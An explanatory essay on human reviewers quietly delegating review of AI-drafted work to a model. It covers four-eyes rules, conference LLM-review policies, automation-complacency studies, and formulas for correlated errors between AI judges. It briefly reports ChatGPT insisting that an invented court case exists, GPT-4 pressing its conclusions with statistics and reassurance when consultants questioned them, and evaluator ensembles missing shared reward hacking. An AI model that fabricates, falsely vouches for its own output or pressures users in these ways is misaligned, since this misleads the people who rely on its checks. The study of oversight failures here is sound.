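# When Human Reviewers Quietly Use the Same AI to Review AI Output

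## What a second reviewer is for, and what delegation removes

Many organisations let an AI system draft reports, software or legal briefs and require a person to approve the draft before anyone relies on it. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs, or "models"), such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, which produce text. The approval is a two-party check, meaning that work counts as approved only after someone other than its producer has judged it. The check can fail without leaving a trace in the paperwork if the reviewer asks the model that wrote the draft, or a similar one, whether the draft is sound and signs off on the answer.

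Suppose a manufacturer asks a model for a report on whether a supplier is financially safe to rely on, and the company's credit manager must approve it. The draft gives the supplier's debt as 4 million euros, but that is only the short-term debt, and the accounts show a total of 14 million. The credit manager, short of time, pastes the draft into the same model and asks whether the analysis is sound. The manager gets back a yes and two suggested wording changes, accepts both, and signs. The approval log now lists a model as author and a manager as reviewer, but nobody has compared the debt figure with the accounts.

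A reviewer delegates when they let a model form the judgement they were asked to form. The term is not meant as an accusation, since a manager may honestly believe that the model reads accounts better, and may be right.

### What the second party supplies

Finance departments call the two-party check the four-eyes rule. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* describes a second, "independent and competent" individual who reviews any activity that carries material risk, to guard against ordinary mistakes and internal fraud. *Four eyes*, in the treasurers' reference work ACT Wiki, says that no employee should be able both to commit and to conceal a fraud or an error. The rule is one form of separation of duties, which means splitting a task so that nobody controls it from start to finish. Syracuse University's *Internal Control Types and Activities* applies separation of duties to processing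 student grades as well as to handling money.

Software has a stricter version in SLSA's *Source*, part of a standard for protecting software from tampering. At its highest level, two trusted persons, defined as humans, must agree to every change to a protected branch. If the author alters the change during review, the reviewers must look at the alteration too.

The most obvious benefit of a second reviewer is a separate chance to notice a fault. A credit manager who opens the accounts may see the 14 million, or may remember that the supplier asked for early payment last spring. The model has no such memory. If the manager pasted in only the draft, the model also had no accounts to compare it with. If the manager attached the accounts, the model could still make the same mistake of treating short-term debt as total debt. A second pass by the model can catch some errors, so delegation removes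 only part of the benefit, but more is lost when the two passes share more of the same errors.

The check also supplies a person who answers for the verdict, and that person remains formally responsible after delegating the work. In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers suing an airline filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The lawyer who signed the brief had not written it. According to the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), he had reviewed it for flow and grammar without reading any of the cited cases. The court sanctioned him and the colleague who did the research, and held their firm jointly responsible. The court could punish him because he had signed the brief, but his responsibility for it did not prevent the false citations from being filed. The airline's lawyers, who had a strong incentive to check the citations, were the first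 to report that the cases could not be found.

The third benefit is deterrence. Authors take more care when they expect a colleague to read closely. Separate duties also make dishonesty harder, because a wrongdoer needs an accomplice. The US standards agency NIST, in text reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.04*, writes that they reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion". If the manager secretly delegates the review to a model, the deterrent lasts as long as authors believe that the manager reads their work. Once they suspect the delegation, they can run the same review in advance. An analyst who wanted the supplier approved could reword the draft until the model passed it and only then send it to the manager.

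### The self-review threat and the meaning of independence

Auditors call the danger of judging one's own work a self-review threat. IESBA, the board that writes the international ethics code for accountants, lists it among five threats to compliance with the code's principles, along with self-interest, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. According to *Objectivity*, a set of study notes from techaccountingpro, a self-review threat may arise when accountants must re-evaluate their own earlier judgement. The standard example is someone who prepares a company's figures and then audits them. Such a threat does not establish that the accountant is biased. The 2026 code of ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, requires accountants to identify and evaluate threats and to address any that exceed an acceptable level, for instance by applying safeguards.

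The credit manager wrote none of the supplier report, so the paperwork shows no self-review, but the same model produced both the analysis and the opinion on it. The parallel with auditing is imperfect, because a human auditor may protect earlier work out of pride or fear of blame, while a model in a new session has no record of having written the draft. In both cases, though, whatever caused the original error is still present during the second review.

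Software security offers a closer match. SLSA's *Threats and mitigations* describes a programmer who proposes a change from one account and approves it from another, a "sock puppet". The remedy is to require two different trusted persons. That would not catch the credit manager, who is a separate person with a real account, because an access system cannot detect duplicated judgement.

Independence therefore needs a definition that does not count names. Two judges are independent if knowing that one of them has missed a fault makes it no likelier that the other has missed it too. For the special case of one model reviewing another's output, Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, separates four conditions:

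- **Context:** the reviewing model has not seen the conversation that produced the work.
- **Timing:** it reviews once, with no memory of earlier rounds.
- **Structure:** it does not occupy a subordinate role that invites deference.
- **Model:** it is a different model from the producer.

If the credit manager opened a new session, the query met every condition except the last. Song cautions that even using a different model doesn't guarantee different training data or unrelated errors.

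### How much the reviewer hands over

Reviewers use models for many things, and most of the disagreement is about where help becomes delegation. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had to draw that line for 2026 because its reviewers are researchers who use these tools daily. It adopted two policies, one that bans any use of LLMs in reviewing and one that permits limited use. The permissive policy, applied to the supplier report, gives the following scale.

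| What the manager asks the model for | What the manager still has to judge | Permissive policy at ICML |
|---|---|---|
| Better wording for a review already written | Everything | Allowed |
| Help with understanding, such as what a loan covenant is | Everything, with some risk of a wrong explanation | Allowed |
| A list of possible faults | Whether each fault is real, and what the list omits | Banned |
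| The verdict | Whether to accept it | Banned |
| The whole review, verdict and text | Whether to sign it | Banned |

Polishing and help with understanding count as AI-assisted review, in which a person judges and a model helps with reading or wording. Fully generated review is the other extreme, in which the model supplies both judgement and text. Asking the model for a verdict is delegation even if the manager then writes up the reasons by hand. Asking for a list of faults is harder to classify, because it leaves the manager something to decide but also directs their attention. A manager who works through eight listed points may feel finished without having thought about debt.

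The organisers' top priority, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, was to keep LLMs from evaluating papers or composing reviews. Senior researchers had warned them that delegated reviews are worse and undermine authors' trust. They allowed polishing partly because about 70 percent of the past reviewers who answered their surveys said they were likely to use a model for it, and about 40 percent said that a ban on writing help would hamper them. The samples were small, with 150 replies in one survey and 74 in the other. The organisers also allowed two of the other leading uses, explaining background concepts and searching for related work, but banned the fourth, summaries, as incompatible with human assessment. Banning summaries while allowing polishing makes sense, because whoever summarises the supplier report decides whether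 to mention the debt figure.

Shah, Gorman and Kamath (2026) reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference had rejected 497 papers linked to 398 reviewers who broke rules on LLM use that they had agreed to.

### Which model answers, and who knows

The same request can go to a model closer to or further from the one that wrote the report. The closest option is to ask in the conversation where the model wrote it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study that logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants, who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 kept its conclusion and added supporting statistics, then apologies and reassurance. Downes, a commentator on learning technology, objects that the study used a 2023 model and that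 the exercise may have had no correct answer, which would make it hard to call the persistence a mistake. *Mata v. Avianca* is a clearer example because ChatGPT had invented the decision in question. When one of the lawyers asked whether it was real, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist". He gave the court conflicting accounts of when he had asked.

Opening a fresh session removes the earlier conversation, but this may improve the review only slightly. Song had a model plant 150 errors in 30 items it had written, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Song then compared reviewers on F1, a score that combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that matched a planted one. The model that wrote the items scored 27.1 percent in its original conversation and 28.6 percent in a fresh session, a difference that was not statistically significant.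 The reviewer in the fresh session also did not see the original request, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the conversation.

Song did not test a sibling model, meaning another one from the same developer. Siblings probably share much of their training data and methods, which would place them between a fresh session and a rival company's model.

Adding a review by another developer's model measurably improved error detection, but the cause remains unclear. One fresh review by the producing model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent of Song's planted errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two fresh reviews by the producing model. But the mixed pair did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come as much from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer as from its being a different model. A cheaper model from a third company, reviewing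 alone, scored no better than the producing model reviewing its own work.

Disclosure changes what other people can do about a delegated judgement, but not the quality of the judgement itself. If the credit manager writes beside the signature that a model reviewed the report, the finance director can ask somebody to check the accounts. In 2026 ICLR, another machine-learning conference, required disclosure of any LLM use. *AI's latest casualty*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that under ICML's permissive policy, by contrast, an author could not tell whether a reviewer had used a model for style or for the entire review.

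Every real case falls somewhere on all three scales. If a reviewer uses the AI in the original conversation to polish a review's wording and doesn't disclose it, that may break a house rule, but it doesn't weaken the check. With the supplier report, the reviewer left the verdict to the model that produced the work and didn't disclose it, so the company believes it has a safeguard that it mostly lacks.

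### Two things that resemble it

In openly automated review, a model also does work that a person might have done, but everyone knows it. SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot" from two-party review if it has authorised the program to act in explicitly defined contexts. Walsh likewise recommends "judge agents", models that criticise other models' output as a standing part of the process. Such a reviewer may share all the producer's blind spots, but the organisation can measure its misses, replace it, or keep a human check for the riskier cases. The organisation cannot do this if it does not know that a human reviewer has delegated the review to a model.

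Over-trust is a different failure, in which a reviewer gives too much weight to an AI recommendation supplied by the organisation itself. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators assessed nearly 50 entries to an innovation challenge, some with no AI help, some with a pass-or-reject recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a written rationale. The rationale could make the advice more persuasive without making the decisions more accurate. Those evaluators were still judging the entries, with advice that the organisers had chosen and could study. A reviewer who delegates the judgment to a model may do so just because they are busy, even if they don't trust the model much.

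### Hard cases

If a credit manager reads the accounts and writes down that the debt figure looks wrong before asking the model, the manager has already formed a judgement, so the two-party check has taken place and the model's answer is a further opinion. ICML similarly recommends that its reviewers write the summary, the strengths and weaknesses, and the overall judgement without the LLM, then use it for polish. But if the model replies that the 4 million figure is correct and the manager deletes the objection without going back to the accounts, the log records the model's verdict. A dated note of the manager's first view would let a reader tell the two cases apart.

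A manager who takes the draft to another developer's model has still delegated, though to a more independent judge. A 2025 California appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, came close to this. The lawyer had "enhanced" his briefs with ChatGPT and then checked their accuracy with other AI platforms, according to AM 1380 The Answer's *CA court hits lawyer with $10K fine for AI citations, issues warning*. The court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated, in an opinion reprinted in APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025). One case cannot show how often such cross-checks fail, and differently named products sometimes run on the same model. The court held that the responsible lawyer must personally read and verify every citation.

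The hardest case is the manager who delegates and then checks every point. Much depends on which points those are. A manager who checks each claim in the report against the accounts is doing the review, and the model's opinion is an extra. A manager who checks only the points in the model's answer will remove false alarms but won't find faults the model missed. In Song's experiment, the best pairing of two models still missed 65 of the 150 planted errors, and a person who carefully checked everything those two models reported would have missed the same 65.

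## Why reviewers hand the judging to a model without saying so

The credit manager was short of time, partly because of AI, and so pasted the supplier report into a model. A model can draft such a report in minutes, so more of them arrive, but each one still takes hours to compare with the accounts. After the first few turn out to be sound, the manager begins to skim, and then to ask the model instead, because checking the next report takes almost as much work as reviewing it from scratch and usually turns up no problems. The manager doesn't tell the finance director because that would invite blame.

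### More work for the same hours

The growth in volume is easiest to see in science. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an analysis of more than two million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Authors who adopted LLMs increased their output by 23.7 to 89.3 percent, depending on field and background. Patent offices may face similar pressure. Japan's office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

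Naito describes the resulting limit with an inequality. Proper review is possible only while V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. A finance team with 100 hours a month can give 20 reports five hours each. If the number of reports doubles, the team must either leave half of them unread or spend two and a half hours on each. If the load grows by 30 percent a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the staff postpones the shortfall by only 2.6 years. The model is theoretical, and Naito has not calibrated it against a real institution.

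There is older evidence that less time per item weakens review. Naito cites a 2017 study by Frakes and Wasserman of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After promotion, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

The temptation to automate remains even when an organisation recruits reviewers as fast as the work grows, because a larger committee doesn't give any reviewer more free time. The AI conference AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 meeting, about double the previous year's number, and its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000 members. But Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that early-career researchers do much of this reviewing, almost always unpaid and on top of an already heavy workload.

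### Why a quick look feels sufficient

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times they had accepted its output without evaluating it. One said they checked at first and then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

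The same team then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks and a coding agent, a model that writes and edits code on its own. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that the code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and passed those tests but contained a silent defect in two. They told participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the team had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

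Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairs, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. Advanced programmers resolved 57.1 percent of the silent defects, while beginners resolved 16.7 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, which suggests that people don't learn to check a model's work just by using one often.

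A visible failure made participants more alert, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

A much larger experiment found no such effect of recent experience. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowd workers (people paid to do small online tasks) check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Some workers saw three correct figures first and others saw three wrong ones, but this did not change how well they judged the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change trust formed over months of using AI. Workers who were already more sceptical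 of AI did catch more errors.

The kind of error mattered most. Workers caught 82 percent of slips such as two confused digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. When spotting the error required understanding the rules for a valid figure, they caught only 31 percent. The supplier's 4 million is a real number from the accounts, so a manager who only checks that it appears there would pass it. To see the fault, the manager has to ask which debts the figure should include.

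Objecting also takes more effort than agreeing. Beck and colleagues required half of the workers to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. The effect was small, but the extra work was only typing in one number. If the credit manager objects to the debt figure, somebody has to go through the accounts, correct the report and explain the delay.

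Making checking easier may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) note that verifying an agent's work can take longer than doing the task oneself. They designed a clearer interface for a web-searching agent, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used both the old and the new interface to judge answers, half of which were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9 percent with the old interface and 77.1 percent with the new one, which the researchers do not regard as a meaningful improvement. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, but when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it (4.82 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.64). The researchers suspect that the green check marks raised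 this confidence, because they appeared beside a requirement even when the agent had wrongly recorded it as met.

### Taking the model's answer

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what happens when people can ask a model for the judgement itself. Across three experiments, 1,372 people solved puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the correct answer or a confident wrong one. In the first experiment, compared with people who had no chatbot, those who had one were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. According to Wharton's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), having the chatbot also made people more confident, although it was wrong about half the time.

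Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", but their results also show why sensible people delegate. The gain from a correct answer was larger than the loss from a wrong one, so someone who consults a mostly reliable model will usually do better. But a second reviewer is there mainly for cases where the first judgement was wrong.

Wrong AI advice can also keep reviewers from admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which people who received wrong AI advice almost stopped choosing "I don't know". When they weren't paid for accuracy, they answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, and felt surer of their answers. A credit manager who admits they don't understand the loan structure can send the report to someone who does. If the model gives them a confident explanation, the report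 may never reach that person.

Bonuses helped in some of these experiments. In Shaw and Nave's third, with 450 participants, a 20-cent bonus for correct answers and immediate feedback led people to reject 42 percent of faulty advice, up from 20 percent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. Beck and colleagues found no meaningful effect from a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of their workers. Their task may have been too hard for extra motivation to help, or the bonus too small and too unlikely. Their workers also got no immediate feedback, and reviewers ordinarily don't either. It can take a year for a supplier to default, and by then nobody may remember who approved the report.

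Requiring approval does not solve the problem by itself. In *Usable Is Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) had 63 people try a tool that drafts literature reviews and stops at several points until a researcher approves its work. After about 15 minutes, 35 percent reported high trust in its summaries without further human checking. Those who expected to save more time tended to report more trust, though the correlation was weak. The study measured reported trust and did not observe whether people checked.

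### An illustrative decision rule

A simple rule brings these pressures together. It is illustrative, and the numbers below are invented. A reviewer delegates when

c > q × S + b

where c is the value of the time saved, q the chance of detection, S the cost of the sanction, and b the worth that the reviewer places on judging personally. All the quantities except q are in hours of the reviewer's time.

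Suppose that delegating the supplier report saves the credit manager 5 hours and that a formal reprimand would be as bad as losing 200 hours. If the manager places no value on judging personally, deterrence needs a chance of detection above 2.5 percent (5 ÷ 200). If the manager values doing the review personally at 3 hours, a chance above 1 percent is enough. If that value is above 5 hours, the manager will do the work even with no chance of being caught. A milder sanction, as bad as losing 20 hours, would need a detection chance above 25 percent to deter a manager who places no value on judging personally. ICML's sanction was at the severe end, since a rejected paper can represent months of work.

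The value of b depends partly on what the reviewer thinks of the model. A manager who believes that the model reads accounts better may think that using their own judgement would serve the company less well, in which case b is negative and only the sanction discourages them from using the model. The rule also assumes that the reviewer makes a choice, but a sanction can't deter someone who doesn't notice what they are doing. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that when busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

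### Why better models make it worse

A more accurate model gives a reviewer fewer faults to find, which makes each one easier to miss. Naito cites visual search experiments by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in which people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Reading a report differs from scanning an image, but reviewers also have to stay alert through a long run of sound reports.

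Reviewers may also stop trying. Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with help from either a better AI or a worse one that was 75 percent accurate. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, which Dell'Acqua called "falling asleep at the wheel". Those with the worse AI stayed more critical and improved their own skills.

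The decision rule shows how accuracy weakens deterrence. Suppose the manager would catch 80 percent of serious faults by judging personally, while a delegated review would catch none. The manager values each catch at 50 hours and has no other reason to judge personally. Suppose also that half of missed faults come to light, and that delegation is discovered only when one does. Delegating still saves 5 hours, and the sanction is still 200 hours.

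| Drafts with a serious fault | Worth of judging personally (b) | Detection chance needed | Detection chance available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 hours | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.4 hours | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.04 hours | 2.5% | 0.05% |

With the least accurate model, the manager has good reason to read the accounts. Once only one draft in a hundred has a serious fault, the manager gains by delegating the review, because there is less to find and less chance that a missed fault will reveal the delegation. An organisation that wants to keep the review honest then needs a way to detect delegation that doesn't depend on a missed fault coming to light.

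Paying reviewers for accuracy runs into the same difficulty, which Bastani and Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, because they must put effort into reviewing work that is almost always correct. A rational employer might therefore delay adopting a better model, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

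*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a more general proof. Its main example is a paid annotator, someone who labels data and can submit the AI's label without looking at it. The employer can see whether the final label is correct, but not how much effort went into it. If the AI is wrong with probability p, and careful checking would catch a share k of its errors, then checking raises the chance of a correct result by only p × k. Suppose the credit manager would need 5 hours to check a report and would catch 80 percent of the AI's errors. To make checking worthwhile, a bonus for each correct report would have to be worth 62.5 hours of pay if p is 10 percent, and 625 hours if p is 1 percent.

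Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers and workers are indifferent to risk, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. For more complicated schemes that reward accuracy, including random spot checks and comparisons with other workers, the minimum they prove grows more slowly, but still without limit as p approaches zero. The proof assumes workers who care only about money and effort, so a professional who takes pride in the work may need much less. Yin and colleagues also show that an employer can avoid these rising payments by planting known errors in the work and paying workers to catch them, because the employer decides how common those errors are.

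Better models can still improve results overall, even when reviewers miss a larger share of the faults. Suppose the share of faulty drafts falls from 10 percent to 1 percent, while the share of those faulty drafts that the reviewer passes climbs from 20 to 60 percent. Out of 1,000 drafts, 20 faulty ones used to get through and now only 6 do, so the company is better off even though the review contributes less. Naito replies that volume rarely stays constant. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half.

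### Why reviewers keep quiet, and how many do

People who admit to using AI can damage their reputation. The software company Atlassian asked nearly 1,000 US office workers to rate a hypothetical colleague. According to Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, the workers were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a high-visibility project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. The penalty is probably larger for a reviewer, because the organisation asked for that person's judgement, not just a finished document.

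The best survey of concealment comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 57 percent of employees hide their use of AI and present AI-generated work as their own, and that 66 percent rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. The survey covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to the school's *Media and Events* page. But TechInformed notes that the fieldwork ended in January 2025, and AI use has since become much more ordinary.

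Concealment may have fallen since then. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) covers a survey of 2,037 working US adults for WalkMe, a company that sells AI software to businesses. The share who admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own fell from 48.7 percent in 2025 to 32.5 percent in 2026. In Atlassian's research, about three in four workers said they were open about their AI use with managers and colleagues. Concealment could still be common, because someone can talk freely about using AI but not mention it on a particular report.

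Shadow AI, the use of tools that an organisation has not approved or does not know about, overlaps only partly with concealed delegation. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* describes a survey by the software company PagerDuty in which 66 percent of office professionals said they had done work with AI tools that they thought their employer did not permit. Many of them may have used those tools only for drafting or research. The credit manager, by contrast, could delegate the whole verdict to a model that the company pays for and encourages everyone to use.

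These surveys cover people who present AI output as their own in any kind of work, including reviewers who sign a model's verdict. Naito cites a more direct figure for peer review, an estimate that 21 percent of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated.

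## How much a check catches when reviewer and author share errors

The number of faults a delegated review catches depends on how often the model passes faulty items in general, and on how often it passes the items that the producer got wrong.

### The formula for two judges

Suppose two judges assess the same 1,000 false claims, such as wrong debt figures in supplier reports. The first judge wrongly accepts 100 of them, a miss rate of 10 percent (p₁), and the second accepts 50, a miss rate of 5 percent (p₂). When the judges disagree, somebody can look again. When both accept a false claim, it goes through without a warning. The share of false claims that both accept is the rate of false agreement, FA, for which Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give this formula:

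FA = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁ × p₂ is the overlap expected by chance. If the errors are independent, the second judge accepts 5 percent of the 100 claims the first wrongly accepted, the same rate as for any others. Both judges therefore accept 5 claims, or 0.5 percent of the 1,000.

The rest of the formula is the extra overlap that comes from the judges' tendency to err on the same claims. The error correlation ρ is 0 for independent errors and rises as more of them coincide. Each square root is a standard deviation, which measures how much a judge's record varies when errors count as 1 and correct verdicts as 0. Here the standard deviations are 0.30 and about 0.22, and their product is about 0.065. A correlation of 0.3 therefore adds 0.3 × 0.065, or about 2 percentage points, which brings FA to about 2.5 percent.

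FA also can never exceed the smaller of p₁ and p₂, here 5 percent, because the two judges cannot both accept more false claims than the more accurate one accepts alone. It reaches 5 percent if the first judge accepts every false claim that the second accepts. The correlation is then about 0.69 and cannot go higher, because the first judge still accepts 50 false claims that the second rejects. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore more than two fifths of the maximum for this pair.

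Coverage is the share of the more accurate judge's errors that the other judge exposes by disagreeing:

C = 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂)

| Error correlation (ρ) | False claims that both accept, out of 1,000 | False agreement (FA) | Coverage (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | about 25 | about 2.5% | about 51% |
| about 0.69 | 50 | 5% | 0% |

The judges are equally accurate in all three rows. For this pair, every additional 0.1 of correlation costs about 13 percentage points of coverage.

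Lower correlation does not guarantee a better check. Suppose a judge with a correlation of only 0.1 but a miss rate of 20 percent replaces the second one. FA is then 3.2 percent, worse than the 2.5 percent for the more accurate judge at a correlation of 0.3. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar trade-off in majority votes, where groups of three models of unequal quality were on average less accurate than their best member.

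The formula also fits a producer and a reviewer, because a producer who writes a false claim has in effect accepted it. With the producer as the first judge, the reviewer passes FA / p₁ of the producer's errors. For the reviewer here, who misses 5 percent of false claims in general, that is 5 percent if the two judges' errors are independent, about 25 percent at a correlation of 0.3, and 50 percent at the ceiling. For this reason Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, argues that anyone measuring a reviewer's miss rate must use the producer's own errors, not invented ones or somebody else's. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) supports this, finding that models accept wrong solutions more often when these resemble their own.

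### Why agreement does not reveal which case holds

An organisation usually sees only the verdicts, and the same verdicts can appear whether or not the judges share errors. Suppose a log lists 1,000 claims. Both judges accepted 50 of them, the first judge alone accepted another 50, and both rejected the other 900. If all 1,000 claims are false, the judges are at the ceiling and coverage is zero. But if the 50 claims that both accepted are true and the rest are false, the second judge made no errors and every error by the first judge led to a disagreement.

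Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, explains this by treating each model's answer as the sum of the right answer, an error that all the models share, and an error of its own. Suppose the correct figure from the supplier's accounts is 14 million euros, but two models both leave out the long-term debt, a shared error of 10 million. One reports 4.0 million and the other, through a slip of its own, 4.1 million. Subtracting one answer from the other leaves only 0.1 million, because the correct figure and the shared error both cancel out.

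Gun also measured the effect using four models that read the same selected passages from 15,600 annual reports of US companies and looked for numerical limits in loan terms, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Gun then changed one rule that all four shared, so that limits in attached loan contracts also counted. The share of reports that each model flagged rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. Other models then read a sample of the reports in full and found a limit in about 5 percent of those in which all four had found none.

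All 16 shared misses in that sample came from shared rules, such as which passages the four models received or which kinds of clause the prompt asked for. None was a clause that the models had in front of them and overlooked. Gun compares this to four witnesses who watched an event through the same window. A credit manager who pastes only the draft into a rival company's model is using a different model but still limiting it to what the draft contains.

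Agreement among models that score answers has the same limitation. Afrin and Shihab (2026) show in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that neither the models' scores nor the disagreement between them can identify an error they all share without an outside reference or some further assumption.

Agreement is weak evidence of correctness. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. More consistent answers were more often right in all twelve comparisons. But on a hard science test, GPT-4.1, now an old model, gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time in 77 percent of cases, and 48 percent of those consistent answers were wrong.

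### Asking about a claim and its opposite

A reviewer can prove some errors without knowing the right answers. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for answers that contradict each other. If a model gives a football team a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup but only a 40 percent chance of surviving the group stage, at least one forecast is wrong, though the contradiction doesn't show which.

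Gorbett and colleagues extend this idea to two judges. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one is true, and ask each judge about both separately. For the supplier, the pair could be "total debt is below 10 million euros" and "total debt is 10 million euros or more". A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If both judges accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs where this happens is called the consistency floor. It is a guaranteed minimum for false agreement and can be calculated without an answer key.

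Their example has 100 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false. Both judges accept the false claim in 10 pairs, so the false agreement rate is 10 percent. In 6 of those 10, both judges also accept the true claim and so contradict themselves, which means the check can certify a false agreement rate of at least 6 percent. In the other 4, at least one judge does not contradict itself, so the check cannot certify the shared error. The hardest case is a shared flip, in which both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent and look just like agreement on the truth.

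The supplier's debt would probably produce a shared flip. A model that mistakes 4 million for the total will accept "below 10 million" and reject "10 million or more", and so will any other model that makes the same mistake. In tests on models' text answers, Gorbett and colleagues found that the floor accounted for 30 to 78 percent of false agreement, depending on the dataset, after they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. A judge that never contradicts itself would have a floor of zero no matter how many errors it shared. The guarantee also fails if the pair is worded so that both statements can be false, as with "The supplier has little debt" and "The supplier has a lot of debt".

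### Three signatures, one verdict

The loss grows quickly when several reviewers delegate to the same model. Suppose three managers must each sign a supplier report, so a fault passes only if all three miss it. For illustration, assume that each manager misses 30 percent of faults, independently of the others, while the model misses 70 percent and gives everyone the same verdict.

| Managers who delegate | Calculation | Faults that pass | Faults that would pass if each used an unrelated model |
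|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| One | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Two | 0.3 × 0.7 | 21% | 14.7% |
| All three | 0.7 | 70% | 34.3% |

The finance director sees three signatures however many managers delegate to the model. When one does, a worse reader replaces a better one. When a second does, the panel loses a reader altogether, because any fault the model passes for one manager will also pass for the other. The last column separates these effects. If all three managers delegated to unrelated models that missed faults just as often, 34.3 percent of faults would pass. The rest of the rise to 70 percent comes from sharing one verdict.

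The 2.7 percent is probably too low, since some faults are hard for everybody. Han gives a formula for reviewers who have the same miss rate and correlated errors. With a miss rate of 30 percent and a correlation of 0.3, it implies that three reviewers pass about 9.5 percent of faults. The first reviewer passes 30 percent, the second passes 51 percent of those, and the third passes 62 percent of what remains, because each review leaves a larger share of hard faults. The exact figures depend on Han's assumption about how difficulty varies between faults. Full delegation multiplies the number of missed faults by about 7 relative to this baseline, compared with about 26 if the managers' errors are independent.

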